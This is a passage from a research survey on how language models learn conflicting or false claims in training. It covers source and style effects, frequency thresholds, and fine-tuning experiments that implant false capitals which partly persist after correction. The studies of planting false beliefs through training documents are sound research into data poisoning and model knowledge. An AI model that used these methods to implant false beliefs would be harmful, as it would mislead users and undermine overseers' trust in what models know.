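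Newspapers' score on birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, while their score on majors rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. The wording of the test clearly mattered, but its effects cancelled out in the average across attributes. The rewritten sentences were also not always distinctive. The one for universities uses the phrase "embarked on a journey of knowledge", which is similar to "embarked on a scholarly path" in a sample newspaper text from the training data. The check shows that newspapers' advantage does not depend on a plain test sentence, but it is too weak to rule out source-conditional answering.

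### What a score of 64% can hide

The pairwise score shows which version a model finds more probable, but not by how much. Suppose one model gives the newspaper version a probability of 0.55 for 640 people and 0.45 for the other 360, while a second model gives it 0.99 for the same 640 people and 0.01 for the rest. Both score 64%. The first model has kept both versions in almost equal proportions for each person, as frequency matching predicts. The second has dropped one version for each person, and style partly determines which one.

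The average probability of the newspaper version would be 0.514 in the first model and 0.637 in the second, so reporting probabilities as well as wins would have distinguished the two models. Without them, the experiment can't distinguish frequency matching from a collapse onto one version. It also can't show whether a model explicitly represents disagreement, because none of the test sentences are about whether sources differ. Pairwise scores are also biased when false answers take many forms, because they compare the true answer with only one false answer at a time.

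### Agreement with other documents as an explanation

Newspapers and scientific reports probably agree with the rest of the training data more often than novels do. Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features of a text signal this agreement, and that texts with those features then have more influence on what the models learn. They call this the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis.

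To test it, they replaced style with a feature that had no prior associations. Each text opened with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. They also divided the people into two sets. For each person in the evidence set, a newspaper from each group gave its own version, and additional texts with no named source supported one version or the other in a chosen ratio. For each person in the test set, the only texts were one from each group.

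If Halden were in the test set, a group 1 newspaper would name University A once, a group 2 newspaper would name University B once, and no other text about her would favour either. But for people in the evidence set, nine unsourced texts might agree with the group 1 newspaper for every one that agreed with the group 2 newspaper. If the model then favoured University A for Halden, it could only be because of what it had learned about the newspapers from other people's biographies.

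The model did favour the source with more support. Its scores on the test set stayed close to 50% when support was split 5:5, and rose as the split became more lopsided. At 9:1, the preference grew during training and levelled off around the tenth epoch. The researchers then used a single newspaper, "Global News", for both groups and distinguished them by whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. The model still developed a preference, so it did not need a fixed name to recognise the source.

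This is the paper's strongest evidence because the competing texts about each test person were equal in number and did not differ in style. It also suggests how a model could come to adopt a minority claim. If University B appeared in a few documents of a type that usually agrees with other text, the model might favor it more than its share of the documents would predict. The experiment did not test how large a majority such a source could overcome.

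Li and colleagues also examined the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They averaged the activations for texts from each of four newspapers, two from each group, and used principal component analysis to plot the averages in two dimensions. Newspapers from the same group appeared close together in a model trained with the newspaper's name at the start of each biography, but not in one trained with the name at the end. The first model had apparently learned which newspapers belonged together, although a plot of four sources doesn't show that it used the grouping to choose an answer.

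Finally, the researchers applied the same method to the original comparison between newspapers and novels. Without supporting texts, the model clearly preferred claims written in newspaper style. This preference disappeared with balanced support and reversed when the support favoured novels 9:1. The styles of the test texts stayed the same throughout, so the reversal counts against word order or ease of learning as the whole explanation.

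This does not prove that pretraining produced the original preference in this way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no such experiment during pretraining, because it would have been too expensive, and that their findings may not carry over to real data. Pham and colleagues adapted the design to study conflicts inside the network, using 1,000 people whose biographies conflict and 1,000 whose biographies do not.

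### A test with meaningless source labels

Using a different method, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached a similar conclusion in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then trained models on questions and answers about the aliases and on separate definitions of who each alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags, which served as its source. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, while those with the other never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen".

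In a second stage, the researchers trained the model, Pythia 2.8B, only on new definitions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from each source. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It grew with model size and became noticeable at about one billion parameters.

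The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted agreement. Tags that were right half the time made no difference. When tags were right 95% of the time, a tag's record in other cases affected what the model learned about an alias more than whether the definition fitted the answers about that alias.

One possible mechanism involves gradients, the directions in which training on each example would move the weights. Gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those for the matching questions, even for aliases the model had not yet seen, so learning the definition would also help with the questions. The cause of this alignment is unclear. The effect faded with larger training batches, as one theory predicts, but performance in general also fell.

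The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activations, to identify which tag had introduced the alias in a question. With the usual order of tag, alias and name, the probes failed. The sources had influenced what the model learned without leaving a record that the probes could find. When the alias came before the tag, the probes succeeded, so whether they can identify the source depends on how the text is arranged.

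The experiment does not exactly replicate Li and colleagues' test, since no alias had two competing definitions. When asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. The order reversed when the researchers combined the two stages, and they could not explain why.

### Speakers who are right about the same things

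Real sources don't carry tags, and the same source may be accurate on one subject and wrong on another. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models group sources with common features into "personas", some more truthful than others. When a prompt suggests a persona, the model can answer as that persona would, even on subjects where it has not seen the prompt's source.

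Joshi and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer on arithmetic equations, each beginning with a label for its speaker. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random as the true one. In one version of the data, truthful speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and untruthful speakers at most 20%. In the other, each speaker was truthful about only some operators, with little overlap between speakers, so no group of speakers was truthful about every operator.

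The researchers then withheld one operator from four of the speakers and tested how the model completed those speakers' equations with the missing operator. When the data contained truthful and untruthful groups, the model gave true answers for the speaker who had been truthful on the other three operators and false answers for the one who had been untruthful. Without the groups, it showed no clear pattern and gave false answers even for the most truthful speaker, because the speaker with the most similar record had used the false meaning of that operator.

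A model can therefore separate truthful from untruthful speakers when the outputs within each group share features. But "true" here is only a label for what one group has in common. A group with shared false beliefs would be just as easy to learn, so the result does not show that the model can recognise truth independently.

The model also retained the answer it did not give. Joshi and colleagues used probes on the activations just before the answer to recover the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, depending on the speaker. Probes for answers to unrelated operations recovered about 46% and 25%. The model seemed to compute both answers and then select one to suit the speaker, which Li and colleagues' score could not have detected.

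The evidence from a real model is less direct. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a post-trained model, on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. On unrelated questions from the same test, the share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automated judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to human judges. On a second set of misconceptions, it rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Many questions in the first test contain a false assumption, so the model may partly have learned to say "no" more often.

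In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the speaker labels. Each training example stated two unrelated facts, which were either both correct or both replaced at random, so the truth of the first was a clue to the truth of the second. A one-layer transformer memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training batches. It began to distinguish true first statements from false ones, and to become less confident in the memorised answer after a false one, only after about 7,500 batches.

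Llama 3 8B behaved similarly. The correct ending of a sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Neighbouring claims can therefore indicate that a source is unreliable, even when its style does not. But Ravfogel and colleagues define the true answer as the most frequent one in training, so their model cannot explain why a language model adopts one of two equally common versions over the other.

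### When a document says that it is false

Explicit warnings that a claim is false often don't stop a model from learning it as true, which is surprising if models give less weight to sources that tend to be wrong. *Negation Neglect* describes training on documents that told an invented story, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, while repeatedly warning that it was false. It reports that the rate at which Qwen3.5-397B-A17B treated a set of such claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. When the same documents were in its prompt, the model recognised the claims as false.

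*Believe It or Not* (2025) found a similar gap when each training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. These notices weakened the effect of training only for egregious falsehoods. Recognising an unreliable source and learning less from it are evidently separate abilities. In the tag experiments, the model had repeatedly seen one source contradict the answers it was learning to predict. A warning doesn't provide that experience, which may be why it has less effect.

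Sources also influence answers when both claims are in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 post-trained models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and products. They measured how far the probability of an answer moved when they added the sources' names, which captures both the size and direction of a preference. Overall, government agencies ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Because these are inter-context conflicts, the results show how models use source information in a prompt, not how they learn from it in training.

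Repetition overturned this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models the same table from the same social media user twice, all of them favoured it over a single table from a government agency, although the second copy added no evidence.

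## Experiments on frequency and on the structure of errors

The training loss is lowest when a model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the documents, so repeating a claim should make the model more likely to state it, whether or not it is true. But false statements don't always agree with each other. Suppose 50 documents correctly say that Mira Halden studied at University A and another 50 are wrong. The wrong ones might all name University B, perhaps because their writers copied one press release, or they might name ten different universities in five documents each. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this difference affects what a model learns.

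### Random and coherent errors

Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on math problems with step-by-step solutions in English. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15. A random error replaces one step with a plausible mistake, which might lead to 2x + 11, and the mistake in the next problem is unrelated. A coherent error applies the same false rule to every problem of the same type. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer becomes 2x + 5. A model that has learned this rule can predict the false answer to a problem it has never seen.

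The usual way to score such a model is pair accuracy, the share of cases in which it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. This measure favours the correct answer when errors take many forms. If the 50 wrong documents about Halden name ten universities, a model that matches frequencies gives University A a probability of 0.5 and each wrong university 0.05. University A is ten times as probable as any one of them, so the model gets a perfect score even though it has only reproduced the proportions in its training text.

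Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and calculated the correct answer's aggregate share:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ<sub>i</sub> P(false<sub>i</sub>))

In the Halden example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. Frequency matching gives exactly 50% in the main experiment too, no matter how many forms the errors can take.

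| Model size (parameters) | Random errors, pair accuracy | Random errors, aggregate share | Coherent errors, aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models favoured the correct answer by 9 percentage points, rather than the 37 implied by pair accuracy. On a second set of problems, made with a different generator, the correct answer's share was almost the same at that size, 59.4%. With coherent errors, the models showed no preference for the correct answer. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among answers of equal length, the correct one's share was 49.3% at 86 million parameters.

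The shares for small models with random errors are low partly because these models give probability to answers that never appeared in training. Krestnikov also trained models on arithmetic problems with no false solutions, where the correct answer's share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, because the smallest model gave much of its probability to such unseen answers. This effect can only lower the correct answer's share, so it can't explain the 59.0%.

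Krestnikov also compared the correct answer with only the false answer that appeared in training for the same problem. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 77.6% of the two answers' combined probability. Together with the correct answer's aggregate share of 59.0%, this implies that the false answer received very roughly 17% of the total probability, although it made up half of the training statements for its problem. About 24% went to other errors that never appeared with that problem in training. The model had apparently learned that solutions were often wrong but had not reliably memorized the specific error in each one.

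### More wrong solutions than right ones

Krestnikov also gave the 86-million-parameter model two or four random errors for every correct solution.

| Wrong solutions per problem | Share under frequency matching | Measured share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

(The first measured share is below 59.0% because this analysis kept problems that the main one had excluded.) As the errors multiplied, the correct answer lost probability, but more slowly than frequency matching predicts. The gap between the measured and predicted values grew from 6.3 points to 16.1, or from 7.3 to 11.4 among answers of equal length. Because each condition had only two training runs, Krestnikov concludes only that the preference for the correct answer did not shrink, not that it became stronger.

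A minority answer can therefore keep more than its share of the probability. But the correct solution was in the minority only against all the wrong solutions combined. The errors were random, so they could differ from one another, and no single wrong answer had to be more common than the correct one. In the Halden example, this is like having one document that names University A and four that each name a different university, which is a much easier case for the minority claim than four documents that all name University B.

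Scattered errors also favor the correct answer under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable option. On new problems, 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors answered 52.8% correctly, and those trained with coherent errors answered 35.5% correctly. Some of this gap could arise without any preference for the truth. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and splits the other 0.6 evenly among ten wrong answers, greedy decoding still picks the correct one.

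### What makes an error competitive

Random errors take more forms than coherent ones, and the model cannot predict which one will appear. To isolate the effect of predictability, Krestnikov designed a learnable-selector control. It always scores the correct answer against the same kind of list, with about 17.5 possible wrong answers per problem. It changes only how the wrong answer in the training text is chosen.

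In one version, the choice is random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem selects one of ten fixed amounts to add to the correct product. For example, if the digit 4 selects an addition of 9, the false answer to 14 × 6 is 93 instead of 84. Harder versions use the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers, and one uses all the numbers in a way that the models never learned. The correct answer's shares on new problems of equal answer length were:

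| How the training text chooses the false answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a rule the models never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not tested |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model could not learn to predict the false one. An error that follows a strict rule can therefore have the same effect as a random one if the model fails to learn the rule.

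At 474 million parameters, the model still favoured the correct answer over the selected false one, giving it a 65.1% share when only those two were compared. Much of the probability outside the correct answer's overall share of 43.4% went to other wrong answers on the list, so the model had learned the selection rule only partly. Krestnikov also notes that the low overall share might reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false system, since the random and learnable versions used different problems from the same generator.

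The current version of the paper withdraws several claims made in the first. Krestnikov had argued that training favours the set of answers with the shortest description. One correct rule takes less space to describe than thousands of unrelated mistakes, but no less than one false rule. If compactness were the whole explanation, training should have favoured the truth more strongly when the false rules were more complicated.

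Two experiments initially seemed to confirm this, but the correct answer's apparent advantage came from the model dividing its probability among several false answers. In the first, the training text used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the smallest model's pair accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, but its aggregate share stayed at 48%. In the second, Krestnikov varied how many constants a single false rule contained. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one false answer in the text rose from 55.6% with one constant to 71.8% with 64. Its share against all the false answers the rule could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

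Krestnikov therefore no longer claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. Krestnikov also dropped the claims that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance and that the preference against random errors appears at every model size. The false rule with a single constant was coherent, yet the correct answer stayed above 50% at all four model sizes tested, which remains unexplained. This result shows that coherence alone doesn't guarantee that a model will favor a false rule as often as the truth.

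### From mathematical rules to facts about people

The experiments are limited even within mathematics. The billion-parameter models had only two training runs per condition and saw less than half of their training text. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time against random errors, so the effect may depend partly on the architecture. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

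Facts about people also differ from algebra. A model can calculate the correct answer to a new equation, but it cannot infer Mira Halden's university from her name, so it has to memorise the claim whether it is true or false. The advantage of a true rule over unpredictable mistakes may therefore not extend to a dispute over her degree. If every false document names University B, the result for coherent errors is the closer comparison, and it gives no reason to expect the model to favour the true claim.

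Krestnikov tested factual text by replacing names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. A consistent substitution changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text assigned the original a higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so again they did not favour the truth. Random substitutions raised this to around 70%, but that is weak evidence of a preference for truth, because each paragraph had so many possible false versions that a model with no such preference would still have assigned the original a higher probability in almost every pair.

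Errors in real text probably fall somewhere between fully random and fully coherent. Ravfogel and colleagues examined news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events occurred independently. This is only indirect evidence about mistakes, because an article can correctly report that an event did not happen. Falsehoods can also cluster in an article without supporting one another. In fine-tuning experiments with false documents, *Believe It or Not* found that consistency across documents mattered more than whether they looked realistic, which fits the idea that models are more likely to learn a false claim when documents agree on it.

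### When the majority agrees on one false answer

The most direct test of a united majority varied the proportion of coherent errors in the training data. Krestnikov measured how often the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, assigned a higher probability to the false solution than to the correct one.

| False solutions in the training text | Pairs in which the model favoured the false solution |
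|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

The more common system scored clearly higher. Each problem had only one possible false answer, so probability being split among many errors cannot explain these scores.

The 90.4% is the share of pairs in which the model favoured the false answer, while the 80% that frequency matching predicts is the probability the model gives that answer. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the false answer a probability of 0.8 every time, and would therefore favour it in 100% of pairs. It would also score 100% if the false answer made up only 60% of the training text. A model that had undergone majority collapse would score 100% in both cases too. The actual scores are lower because the model's probabilities varied from problem to problem, and they don't measure how much probability the true answer kept.

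Li and colleagues' preference scores for formal text have the same weakness. The aggregate share would have avoided it, but the paper reports only pair accuracy for these unequal proportions of coherent errors.

The set-up also differs from a dispute over one fact. Each problem in this experiment came with either a correct or a false solution, never both, so the conflict was between two rules that applied to different examples. A model might combine two general rules in proportion to their frequency but handle two memorised claims about Halden differently.

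### How often a fact must appear

A model can fail to recall a minority claim because the claim is rare. If a fact must appear 50 times in the training data before a model can recall it, 30 mentions of University B would be too few even if no document named University A.

The number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact varies widely. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text, with 1 to 256 biographies per person. Their model, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts it saw eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at roughly 10 exposures to 80% at roughly 100. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that in models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled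 off around 1,000.

Training with lower-precision arithmetic can increase the number of exposures a model needs to recall a claim. When Lu and Zhang switched from a 16-bit number format to a 4-bit one, the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its loss on ordinary web text rose by only about 2%. A model can therefore lose rare claims with little visible change in its overall quality.

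In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a much sharper threshold. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with web text and trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. They counted a fact as learned only if the model's greedy answer matched it exactly.

| Biographies' share of the training text | Accuracy |
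|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Longer training did not help the models below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended the 20% run to 512 billion tokens, by which point each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero.

Even 3,000 mentions can evidently be too few if they are far enough apart, which may be why this result seems to contradict Lu and Zhang's finding of substantial learning within 100 exposures. The two experiments differ less in the rate of exposure than in the total. In the extended run, the model saw a given person's biography about once every 170 million tokens. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the rate was 10 to 100 exposures per billion tokens, or one every 10 to 100 million tokens. The studies used different models and scoring methods, so their thresholds should not match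 exactly.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a competition for limited storage. A model lowers its loss most by using its capacity where each additional unit helps most, either on general patterns in web text or on individual biographies. If a biography appears too rarely, the web patterns are always a better use of the space. Once it appears often enough, storing it becomes worthwhile, and many equally common biographies cross the line together. The theory predicts that

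threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M<sup>α+1</sup>

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The researchers estimated α + 1 as 1.283 from the web loss and measured an exponent of 1.152 in a separate experiment in which some people appeared more often than others. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

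Discarding data can increase what a model learns. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from biographies of 1.28 million people. When Gu and colleagues removed nearly half the people from the data but kept biographies at the same share of the training text, accuracy rose to 39.8% because each remaining person appeared more often.

### Forgetting between mentions

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns new facts at each training step. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with published training data, and inserted passages about invented people and events. In the conditions with repetition, the model saw each passage ten times, 100 steps apart. The probability it assigned to the new fact jumped after each exposure, then declined as training continued on other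 text.

Chang and colleagues use the rate of decline to propose a learnability threshold, the longest interval between mentions at which a model can still accumulate knowledge of a fact. If mentions are further apart, the model loses what it gained from one before it encounters the next. They also found that exact copies raised a fact's probability faster than paraphrases, but the gain faded faster too. A claim learned from thirty reprints of one press release may therefore fade faster than the same claim learned from thirty separately written documents.

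In the Halden example, mentions of University B are on average more than twice as far apart as mentions of University A. Between mentions of University B, each document that names University A also directly lowers the probability of University B. Chang and colleagues did not test competing facts, but they note that conflicts between older and newer information could change the threshold.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on invented biographies first learned how common each answer was in the whole population. Performance then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people, before the models learned to connect names with the right answers. A model still in the flat period might give both of Halden's universities some probability only because many other people attended them, which can look as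 if the model had learned conflicting statements about Halden.

Frequency thresholds are less clear in natural text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall, and did so from early in training. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked a one-billion-parameter model at intervals during training, found exceptions. The model learned about 8% of facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only one to ten times in an interval, and forgot about 5% of those whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times. Some facts are easier to infer or better connected to other knowledge, so a single threshold for all claims is unrealistic.

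### What a threshold would do to a minority claim

Gu and colleagues' theory assumes that each fact has one answer, but a rough calculation extends it to disputed facts. Suppose there are 100 equally common universities, and 70 documents about Halden name University A while 30 name University B. A model with no information about her has an average loss of 4.61. If it stores only University A, with a probability of 0.7, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99 universities, the loss falls to 1.99. Storing University B as well reduces it to 0.61, the lowest possible value.

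Storing either university takes about the same space, but the first reduces the loss by 2.62 and the second by only 1.38. A model with little spare capacity could therefore store the majority answer and leave out the minority one. A larger model, or one trained on more documents about Halden in the same amount of text, might store both.

This differs from majority collapse because the small model in this calculation gives University A a probability of only 0.7. The other 0.3 is spread thinly over many universities, most of which appear in no document about her, so one would need those universities' probabilities to tell the two cases apart.

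### The missing experiment

A search found no study that varies the ratio of two conflicting facts and reports the full probability distribution over answers. In early 2026, Pham and colleagues knew of only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict: Li and colleagues' experiments on formal style, and the DynamicQA study of changing and disputed facts. Li and colleagues report pairwise scores, and DynamicQA uses real facts whose frequencies the researchers did not control.

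Su and colleagues varied the ratio of original to conflicting claims, which makes their experiment the closest in subject, but they scored only the top-ranked answer. Krestnikov's measurements are the closest match, but in his experiment with one, two and four errors, the wrong answers did not form a majority that agreed on one answer.

The missing experiment would also have to separate the effect of a claim being outnumbered from the effect of it being rare. Reducing University B's share from 50 to 5 of the 100 documents about each person makes the claim both rarer and more outnumbered. Researchers could instead keep 30 documents for University B and increase those for University A from 30 to 3,000, in a collection large enough that the rest of the training text barely changes. Frequency matching predicts that University B's probability would fall from 0.5 to about 0.01. A faster fall, with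 the lost probability going to University A, would be evidence of majority collapse.

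## Experiments that add false statements to a model that already knows the truth

The experiments on style and frequency included both versions of a claim in the same round of training. In practice, the versions often come one after the other. For example, a model learns during pretraining that the capital of France is Paris, and is later trained on documents that contradict this, because the fact has changed or the documents are wrong. The later training might overwrite the first answer or store a second one alongside it. A direct question shows only which answer the model currently gives, so researchers have had to test for the other answer in other ways too.

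### False capitals in direct tests

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight open models on short statements about capitals. For one copy of each model, they added false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" to the training text, 1,000 for each chosen country. For another copy, they added true sentences built from the same templates in the same positions. This control is necessary because extra training can damage a model even when every sentence is true. In a side experiment, Llama 3.1 8B named all 12 capitals correctly after truthful training, but when asked to choose between options A and B, it repeated a passage of its training text all 768 times.

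The direct test gave each model five unfinished sentences per country and compared two endings, the true capital and the false one. With L as an ending's average log-probability per token, the score was

preference for the false capital = e<sup>L(false)</sup> / (e<sup>L(true)</sup> + e<sup>L(false)</sup>)

A value above 0.5 counted as a win for the false capital. After the models were trained on false statements, the false capital won 95.8% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the model.

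These wins were narrow, at least in the two smallest models. Their training mix still contained 465 true statements about each country's capital, so 100 false ones made up 17.7% of the total, and 1,000 made up 68.3%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average preference for the false capital rose from 0.174 with 100 false statements to 0.613 with 1,000. In the 1.5B version, it was 0.425 with 500 false statements (51.8% of the total) and 0.570 with 1,000.

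These figures are fairly close to frequency matching and far too low for majority collapse. Some of the closeness may be luck, since pretraining also included text about Paris and the score compares only two answers. Still, the lean was only about 0.6 even when the win rate was 100%.

### From an answer to a decision

Tian and Rizoiu devised a game called Guess the Capital to test whether the false capital also affects the model's decisions. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one from training. The model does not see the board. It answers seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", each about a different group of four. A fixed rule then picks the city that agrees with the most answers.

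The groups overlap so that any two cards differ on exactly four of the seven questions. If the model answers every question as though the capital were Paris, the Paris card matches all seven answers and every other card matches three. A single mistake leaves Paris with six matches and every other card with at most four. Berlin can overtake Paris only if the model sides with Berlin on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or if it does so on two and Berlin wins the tie-break. The rule that picks the card involves no learning and is the same for every model, so two models given the same board can end up with different cards only if their answers differ. A second language model used in place of the rule could have added its own mistakes or corrected the first model's.

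| Model | False capital wins direct test | False card, truthful training | False card, false training | True card, truthful training | True card, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
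| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The false capital won almost every direct comparison, but false choices in the game were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than after truthful training. Scoring explains part of this gap, because a preference of 0.57 counts as a complete win in the direct test, while the game requires a consistent preference across several questions. The form of the question also matters. Qwen2.5-0.5B picked the false capital 94.5% of the time when choosing directly among eight cities, but favored it only 42.4% of the time on a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. More exposure did not close the gap. After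 training with 4,000 false statements per country, the six models tested chose the false card on 5.3% to 19.6% of boards.

Accuracy fell by more than the rise in false choices can explain. Gemma 2 9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy, but its false choices rose by only 10.3 points. If a model answers some questions as though Paris were the capital and others as though Berlin were, the rule may select a third city that partly fits both sets of answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B shows signs of this. Its accuracy dropped from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions whose answer depends on which of the two cities is the capital, but rose from 73.1% to 76.2% on questions whose answer is the same for both. In a smaller run with Gemma, however, accuracy fell on both kinds of question, probably because training on false statements had damaged the model's ability to do the task at all.

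### Correct answers that hide a change

False statements could also affect a model's decisions about facts it still got right. With 500 false statements per country, both of the smaller Qwen models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5B model switched from the true card to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 on which the 1.5B model did. For comparison, two truthfully trained models that differed only in their random seeds disagreed in this way on an average of 3 boards at 0.5B and 1.5 boards at 1.5B.

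It's unsurprising that the two groups led to false choices at similar rates, because the 0.5B model gave the true and false capitals similar probabilities in both. In the cases it still got right on the direct test, false training had cut the true capital's lead from 18.4 to 0.15 nats (units of log-probability) per token. For a capital one token long, that is a fall from about 98 million to one to 1.16 to one. In the cases it got wrong, the false capital led by only 0.30 nats, or 1.35 to one.

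### Other forms of question

The wording of the request also affected the answers that the models wrote themselves. After 128 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-1.5B named the false capital 11 times out of 12 when asked for a city, but named the true one all 12 times when asked for a descriptive sentence. Llama 3.1 8B did the opposite, giving six false answers when asked for a city and 11 when asked for a sentence. Ordinary models also change their answers when a request is reworded, but the truthfully trained Llama and Gemma models never gave the false capitals. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between Qwen and Llama may not be general.

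A harsher version of the experiment produced an even sharper contrast. Tian and Rizoiu removed every true statement about the target countries, added 800 false ones for each country, and computed the training loss only on the answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B then gave the false capital for all 55 direct prompts, including 11 that stated the true one. But it gave the true answer in 10 of 11 reverse lookups, which start from the city instead of the country. It also chose the true answer on 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions and rejected all 11 false statements in a true-or-false test.

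The added training contained no true statements about these capitals, so the true answers must have come from pretraining. The true-or-false result is weaker evidence than the other two, because a model that answered "false" to everything would get the same score. The corresponding answers from the 0.5B model were too unclear to interpret.

Asking a model to name a country's capital first can also change its next answer. When a Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on false capitals was asked only for Chile's currency, it correctly answered the Chilean peso, but when it named the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 questions about currencies and continents, three such models gave the answer that fit the false city 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they answered directly. The correct direct answers don't show that the models had recalled Santiago, since a model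 can know Chile's currency without using its capital to work it out.

### What later training leaves behind

False answers persisted when training continued on text without the target countries. After 2,048 more updates, the number of answers that began with the false capital had risen from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true statements restored the direct answer but did not completely remove the effect of the false training. In the version of the experiment that kept the 465 true statements, corrected models favoured the true capital 98.8% of the time whether or not they had received false training. However, the true capital's median lead was 4.5 to 5.1 nats per token in the models that had received false training and 12.9 to 16.8 in the others. When explicitly told to use the false capital, the models with false training did so on 125 of 165 boards, and the others did so on 72.

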